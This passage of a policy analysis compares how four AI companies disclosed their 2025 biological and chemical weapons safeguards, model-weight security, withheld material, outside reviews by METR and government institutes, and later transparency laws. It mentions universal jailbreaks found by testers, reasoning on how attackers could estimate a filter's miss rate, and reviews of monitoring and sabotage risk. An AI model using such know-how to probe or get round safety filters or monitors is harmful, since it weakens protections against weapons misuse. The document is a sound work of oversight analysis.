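Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its classifiers were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. A reader could easily miss this limit, because the ASL-3 threshold covers all four CBRN fields and the public challenge used questions about chemical weapons.

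OpenAI put biology first because it considered biological threats potentially more severe. Based on OpenAI's description, the topic classifier might not have passed a purely chemical question to the reasoning monitor, although OpenAI also trained the model to refuse violent and illegal requests in general. OpenAI brought in chemistry experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, but the exercise it reported was about designing new biological threats.

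Google's testing was uneven in a different way. It had no open-ended questions of its own about chemical weapons for Deep Think, and relied on multiple-choice questions and outside testers, as it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its expert red teaming may have included chemistry, but Google didn't say which weapons the scenarios involved. Stein-Perlman suspected in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Google mostly meant biology when it wrote "CBRN".

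Of the four companies, xAI disclosed the widest coverage, with filters for both biological and chemical weapons. But in the week after xAI described the chemical filter, Grok 4 still answered a direct question about a chemical weapon, which raises doubts about how well the filter worked.

xAI's two documents don't fit together well on the remaining fields. In its framework, xAI based its conclusion about nuclear and radiological weapons on "assessments to date". In the model card, which has the same date, xAI wrote that it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. The assessments may have been arguments about secrecy and controls on materials instead of tests of the model. Those arguments also suit nuclear weapons better than radiological ones, because many hospitals and factories use radioactive sources.

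Starting with biology makes sense because a single successful attack there could do the most damage. But a company's "CBRN safeguards" may not protect equally well against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Who could steal the weights

Filters don't stop someone who has stolen the model, so each company also had to say something about the security of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides the most widely used scale for such claims. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and identifies 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skills, and estimates how feasible each kind of theft is for each class.

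The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to those classes. A company at SL3 should be able to withstand attackers in the third class and below. *Security*, a talk published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, and SL5 as protection for a target that a state has made a priority. SL2 falls between amateurs and organised crime. RAND also places terrorists in the third class. The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured success rates, and the experts agreed more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do.

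| Company | Claim in 2025 | Attackers left out | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its ASL-3 standard, meaning "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" | States that target it, about ten groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to systems that process weights | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of insiders is "dubious" |
| OpenAI | Several kinds of controls, with no level | Not stated | Nothing substantive; probably slightly above SL2 |
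| Google | SL2 | Not stated, but SL2 does not cover organised crime | Credible but inadequate |
| xAI | Protection against "a motivated non-state actor" | States | "Very implausible" |

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards despite their similar names. Anthropic included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees among the attackers it had to withstand. It left out the strongest attackers, reasoning that a model at this level should not add much to their ability to do harm.

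Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls. To get access to the model weights, an employee needs a physical security key, a written reason and approval from a second person, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the weights of a leading model are so large. A thief could copy two terabytes in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and expected them to become strict enough only over time. It also wrote that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

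The standard is weakest in its treatment of insiders. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and called this a minor revision. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

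Stein-Perlman argued that this probably covers many employees. He added that many outsiders can hack an employee, so a company vulnerable to its insiders is also vulnerable to those outsiders. He presumed that Anthropic changed the rule because it could not meet the old one. His explanation is plausible but unproven, since Anthropic's public summary of the change doesn't give a reason.

His argument is stronger against the wording of the standard than against Anthropic's actual security. A hacker who takes over one employee's account should still need a second person's approval to reach the weights. But the revised standard no longer requires Anthropic to show that this is enough. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, so the change was substantive.

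Google made the most modest claim and the easiest to interpret. It wrote that its security already met SL2, the level its framework recommends for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Its actual security may well be higher. But SL2 does not guarantee protection against organised criminals, and Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of 2025 because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. A terrorist who wanted a weapon could then download the weights without being a good hacker.

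OpenAI listed access controls, stronger infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and teams that handle threats such as insiders. These are sensible, and two resemble Anthropic's measures. But OpenAI didn't say how it had tested them or which attackers they were meant to stop. The passage in the card is short, but the gap matters because security against theft was one of the three claims in OpenAI's argument for releasing ChatGPT agent.

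xAI's assurance, taken literally, is broader than Anthropic's. xAI made no exception for insiders or for the few private groups with the resources of a state, and gave no evidence beyond the one sentence. Stein-Perlman pointed out that even Google doesn't claim to be that secure. He also noted that, according to a news report on the same day, xAI had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public. That is a different kind of failure from losing the weights, but it hardly supports such a confident claim. xAI also said that it protects against large-scale distillation, in which someone trains a new model on Grok's output. RAND counts this among the ways of stealing a model's abilities, and the other three companies didn't mention it in their accounts of weight security.

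By Stein-Perlman's standard, only Anthropic made a detailed claim that would be adequate if true. The speaker in *Security* estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, which is consistent with Stein-Perlman's view. But the talk is undated, and the speaker acknowledged that companies don't publish this information.

A state could also steal the weights and then lose control of its copy. Stein-Perlman wrote that the companies avoid discussing this risk. That is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which listed a stolen and widely shared copy among its seven routes around the safeguards. But Anthropic excluded most state attackers because the model would add little to what they can already do, and this reason doesn't apply to a terrorist who gets the copy later. RAND knew of one earlier leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, that nobody could reverse.

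The companies' plans for stronger security were also uneven. According to Stein-Perlman, only Anthropic aimed to protect future model weights against states. Google's plans went up to SL4, OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI said nothing about future security. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the same approach to technical know-how, which can leak in a short conversation. Such leaks matter less for biological misuse, because someone who learns how to train a leading model still needs the money and computers to do it.

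### Common assumptions

All four companies relied on layers of protection, so a filter may still block a request that gets past the model's training. They also chose what to block in a similar way, by looking for the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. This lets a company let its models answer most biology questions, but the safeguards then depend on the company having identified the right steps.

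Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called their approach precautionary, saying they were acting before they knew whether their models had crossed a threshold. xAI didn't use this language. It was the most definite of the four about its model's abilities in biology, but it gave little evidence that its filters worked.

The same three companies assumed that an attacker needs long, repeated help. Anthropic and OpenAI used this assumption to justify focusing on universal jailbreaks, while Google wrote that the need for many exchanges makes an attempt easier to detect. xAI didn't make this assumption in either document. It warned instead that AI could help people "swiftly overcome bottlenecks" in developing weapons.

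If a company has an independent 5% chance of noticing each dangerous exchange, an attacker who needs 60 exchanges has less than a 5% chance of staying unnoticed (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), while one who needs only five has a 77% chance (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a way of disguising requests that works once may keep working. Even the attacker who needs 60 exchanges would therefore probably do better than this calculation suggests.

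The companies' agreement on these points is weaker evidence than it looks, because they drew on some of the same experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all consulted SecureBio about how an attack might happen or which steps to restrict, and Google used an earlier version of SecureBio's virology test. SecureBio is an obvious choice, since few organisations know enough about both biology and AI. But if its specialists have misjudged how much help an attacker needs, several companies may have built the same mistake into their safeguards.

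## What was withheld, and who could check it

Outsiders can't fully check what the four companies assumed about attackers, because none of them published its threat model in full. The companies also withheld test results, internal arguments or both. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, but the reasons the companies gave don't explain everything they withheld.

### What each company kept back

| Company | Kept back | Reason given |
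|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed threat models, its account of models on other companies' platforms, and other parts of its safeguards report | Company secrets, help to attackers and unfinished analysis; for the platforms, "confidentiality reasons" |
| OpenAI | The internal Safeguards Report, apart from a public summary | Some details are "not suitable for public disclosure", such as those useful to attackers |
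| Google | Threat models, the safety case, red-teaming results and the names of outside testers | "To prevent misuse", for the threat models only |
| xAI | Not identified | Public safety, national security and intellectual property, as grounds on which it "may redact" |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the redactions as a whole, so readers can't tell which reason applies to each one. The exception is the account of other companies' platforms, which Anthropic presumably redacted to keep its agreements with cloud providers such as Amazon and Google confidential.

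The public has OpenAI's summary of the evidence and its Safety Advisory Group's conclusion, but can't check whether the full internal report supports that conclusion.

xAI gave itself the broadest permission to withhold things, yet it published the five steps towards a weapon that it restricts, which Google kept secret. But xAI didn't mark any redactions in its framework or in the Grok 4 model card. When a result is missing, such as Grok 4's answer rate on the questions behind the 1 in 20 limit, readers can't tell whether xAI removed it, chose not to include it or never ran the test.

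### How far the stated reasons go

Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for withholding details about safeguards than for withholding details about training methods. Anthropic had already published a research paper on how to build its classifiers, including what they cost to run. A company also loses little if a rival copies its biological filter, and the public gains.

Writing about the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing detailed information in private is socially and legally hard. She has talked to researchers at AI companies who read their rivals' system cards to learn about this work, but finds that the cards rarely go into enough detail to help them much. She accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property.

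Unfinished analysis is a good reason to delay disclosure, but only until the analysis is finished. Google was still testing Deep Think when it released the model, and three months later it gave its final verdict without evidence. Anthropic withheld preliminary analyses in May 2025 and seems not to have published them in a later edition of the same report.

The companies gave no reason for many of the most important omissions. Google didn't explain why it left out the results of its red teaming. xAI didn't explain why it left out the error rates for Grok 4's filters, or why it deleted the paragraph about the UK AI Security Institute from its model card. Anthropic didn't say why it described the fall in its classifiers' false alarms only as significant, without giving a figure.

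### Whether the figures would help an attacker

The most serious reason for secrecy is that disclosure could help attackers, and this clearly applies to detailed threat models. OpenAI's contains dozens of tactics and techniques, arranged by stage, with notes on where an attacker would want to use AI, so publishing it would be close to publishing a manual. The same concern applies to a working jailbreak, at least until the company has fixed the weakness.

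Danger to the public is a much weaker reason for withholding overall results. Anthropic published the share of dangerous material its classifiers blocked, and OpenAI published how much its monitors caught. Neither company seems to have thought these figures would endanger the public. xAI released similar figures for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, including an unflattering one. So danger to the public does not by itself explain why Google published no such figures for Deep Think, or why xAI published none for Grok 4.

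A defender of Google or xAI could argue that a company should publish only good figures, because they deter attackers while bad ones attract them. This argument has some merit, but a company that follows this rule can't also ask for the benefit of the doubt when it publishes nothing.

Keeping a filter's miss rate secret probably hides it better from the public than from attackers, who can roughly estimate it themselves. Suppose a filter misses either 20% or 2% of disguised questions, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 12 attempts all fail is about 7% with the weaker filter (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07) and about 78% with the stronger one (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), so a dozen questions would usually be enough to tell the two apart. An attacker might lose an account this way, so publishing the rate would save them some trouble. But an honest researcher could lose an account too, and would be more likely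 to obey the rules against trying.

Some other figures would help an attacker more. Someone who knew how long human reviewers took to read flagged conversations could plan to finish before they did. OpenAI and Google therefore had a reasonable case for not publishing how long detection takes, although neither made it. A company could instead have an outside body check the times and publish only whether they stayed below a limit.

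The companies' choices about what to withhold don't closely match how much the information would help an attacker. Anthropic disclosed that its launch classifiers covered only biological weapons, which is arguably more useful to someone planning a chemical attack than any block rate. Google didn't publish Deep Think's rate limits, although users could presumably discover a limit by reaching it.

Describing a defence doesn't necessarily weaken it. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic listed fake model weights among the traps it intended to set for intruders. A thief who knew about the fakes would still have to work out which weights were real.

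### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument for withholding more than seems necessary is that a company can release withheld details later but can't take back what it has published. Safety staff may not know which detail an attacker lacks, and two individually harmless facts from different documents may be dangerous together.

Biosecurity specialists outside the companies are similarly careful. SecureBio keeps private two of the tests it used on ChatGPT agent, including one about working with high-risk human pathogens. Secrecy also keeps a test useful, because a company can train a model on questions it has seen, deliberately or by accident. Google withholds some of its safety test questions even from the staff who develop its models, so that they don't tune the models to the test.

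Requiring a company to publish every bad result may also lead its managers to run fewer difficult tests. Critics can misuse the results too, for example by comparing scores from tests of different difficulty.

These are good arguments for keeping questions, answers and the steps of an attack secret, but weaker ones for withholding counts, such as how many people attacked a filter and how often they succeeded. They also don't rule out showing the secret material to a few trusted outsiders, which all four companies did to some extent or said they might do.

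### Who saw more than the public

The UK AI Security Institute had the deepest access to OpenAI's safeguards that either organisation has described, including the content policy and the monitors' reasoning. Its US counterpart, CAISI, also tested prototypes of ChatGPT agent's defences. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that both used, so the tests are more informative about how well the safeguards handled dangers OpenAI had already identified than about any it had missed.

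Anthropic did not name US CAISI or UK AISI in its May reports on ASL-3. In September 2025, it wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that both had tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They had received internal documents and could see the classifiers' scores. They found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its defences instead of only patching the fault. This makes Anthropic's case somewhat stronger than it looked in May, when readers couldn't know that government specialists had attacked the actual system.

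Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after releasing it. Google described Deep Think's outside testing as "similar to an external audit". The testers chose their own methods, but Google didn't name them and summarised their findings itself, whereas an auditor normally signs a report. xAI wrote only that it "may" give unredacted documents to vetted red teams or government agencies.

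Contracted testers can also have practical problems. Eight people from SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT website. OpenAI disclosed that, during part of the testing, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. Some of SecureBio's results may therefore understate what the agent could do.

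In nearly all these cases, the findings appeared in the company's own system card or blog post, so the company decided what the public would learn. Without OpenAI's card, the public might never have heard of the UK institute's universal attacks on ChatGPT agent.

The institutes have published some findings, mostly in general terms. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that some were becoming much harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This increase supports the companies' claim that the new safeguards helped. Seven hours is still not long, although few attackers have the institute's skills. The institute didn't name the two models, so readers can't use the result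 to compare companies.

CAISI was more specific about a foreign company. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Those requests covered many subjects besides weapons, but the report shows that a government body can name a company and publish its model's failure rate without explaining how to repeat the attack.

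### What METR learned from unredacted reports

The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using material the public couldn't see. The reviews concern models that might act against their developer's wishes or automate AI research, and none covers biological weapons. They are still the best available evidence of how much redactions can change a reader's view.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, though mainly because of the models' limited abilities. But examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of that version would have concluded.

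This is only one case, and it concerns monitoring meant to catch misbehaving AI systems, not people asking about viruses. It doesn't show that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google hid similar weaknesses in 2025, but it makes it harder to assume that redacted material would only add detail to an already accurate account. METR also told the public whether the withheld examples supported or undercut the published account, without printing the examples themselves, and a reviewer could do the same for a biological safety case.

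Anthropic could have removed any passage from the October review or blocked its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it did neither, and that they made only minor changes after its comments. They also described their review as relatively lightweight. Even an unused veto limits how much the public can rely on such reviews, because people would not normally see one that a company had blocked.

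METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended heavily on it. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

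In a companion assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check METR's conclusion, but they know that important evidence is missing and why. None of the four companies told readers as much about what it withheld on its biological safeguards in 2025.

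The same approach can work for several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; xAI did not participate. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A similar sentence in each 2025 system card, signed by someone outside the company, would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

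Anthropic had also used an outside reviewer this way in 2025, for a different risk. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage their users or developers, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic published no comparable outside review of its argument that the same models' biological safeguards were enough.

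In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This made the reviews somewhat less dependent on Anthropic's managers.

### What the law has required since

California and the European Union now have rules that cover these documents, but neither set applied to Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, ChatGPT agent or Deep Think when they were released.

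California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December 2025 framework, includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon. The harm can be deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

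The law lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The companies gave much the same reasons for withholding information in 2025. But developers must now describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If something goes wrong, the state's attorney general could compare the two versions. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

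SB 53 would probably have improved the 2025 documents less than this suggests. It requires companies to summarize their risk assessments, but they don't have to report the share of dangerous questions that a filter blocks. A company that leaves that figure out hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. xAI left its filter's error rates out of the Grok 4.20 card in April 2026, when the law was already in force.

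SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition mostly covers events that have already hurt people. A universal jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would generally not count, and the eleven months in which Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on its contractor platforms probably wouldn't either. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exception might well cover a statement that was false because of a fault the company hadn't noticed.

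The European rules provide for more disclosure to a regulator and less to the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

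Under that chapter, a company sends a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must describe the safeguards and test results, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and include any available reports by independent evaluators. Google would have had to send the AI Office the kind of argument it kept internal for Deep Think. A company has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

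This division makes sense for biological threats, since officials can read details that would be dangerous to publish. Its value depends on whether the AI Office has enough specialists to judge the reports and is willing to act on them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Act gives models released before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply, and Google released Deep Think the day before that cutoff.

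### Outside auditors

The newest check comes from a voluntary agreement with the White House. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement therefore covers all four developers of the 2025 models, including the one that METR's multi-company assessment left out.

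The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Until those standards exist, it is hard to say whether the auditors will examine biological safeguards at all, or what would count as failing.

The independence of outside evaluators is a further problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to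 employees of AI companies.

Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor can force a bank to change, while an evaluator who depends on a company's permission can only publish or leave. But Gyges underrates how much publishing can achieve. METR's review contradicted the company on the strength of Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic let it appear unredacted. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Auditors of biological safeguards could publish their methods, the number of attacks they tried and the failure rate, but not the questions.

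Even an auditor with little authority could compare the list of a company's products with records of where its filters were running, which no reader of a system card can do. This might have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms much sooner. The gap was missing from the earlier reports because nobody had looked, not because it had been redacted, so an auditor would have had to inspect the systems themselves as well as any unredacted reports.
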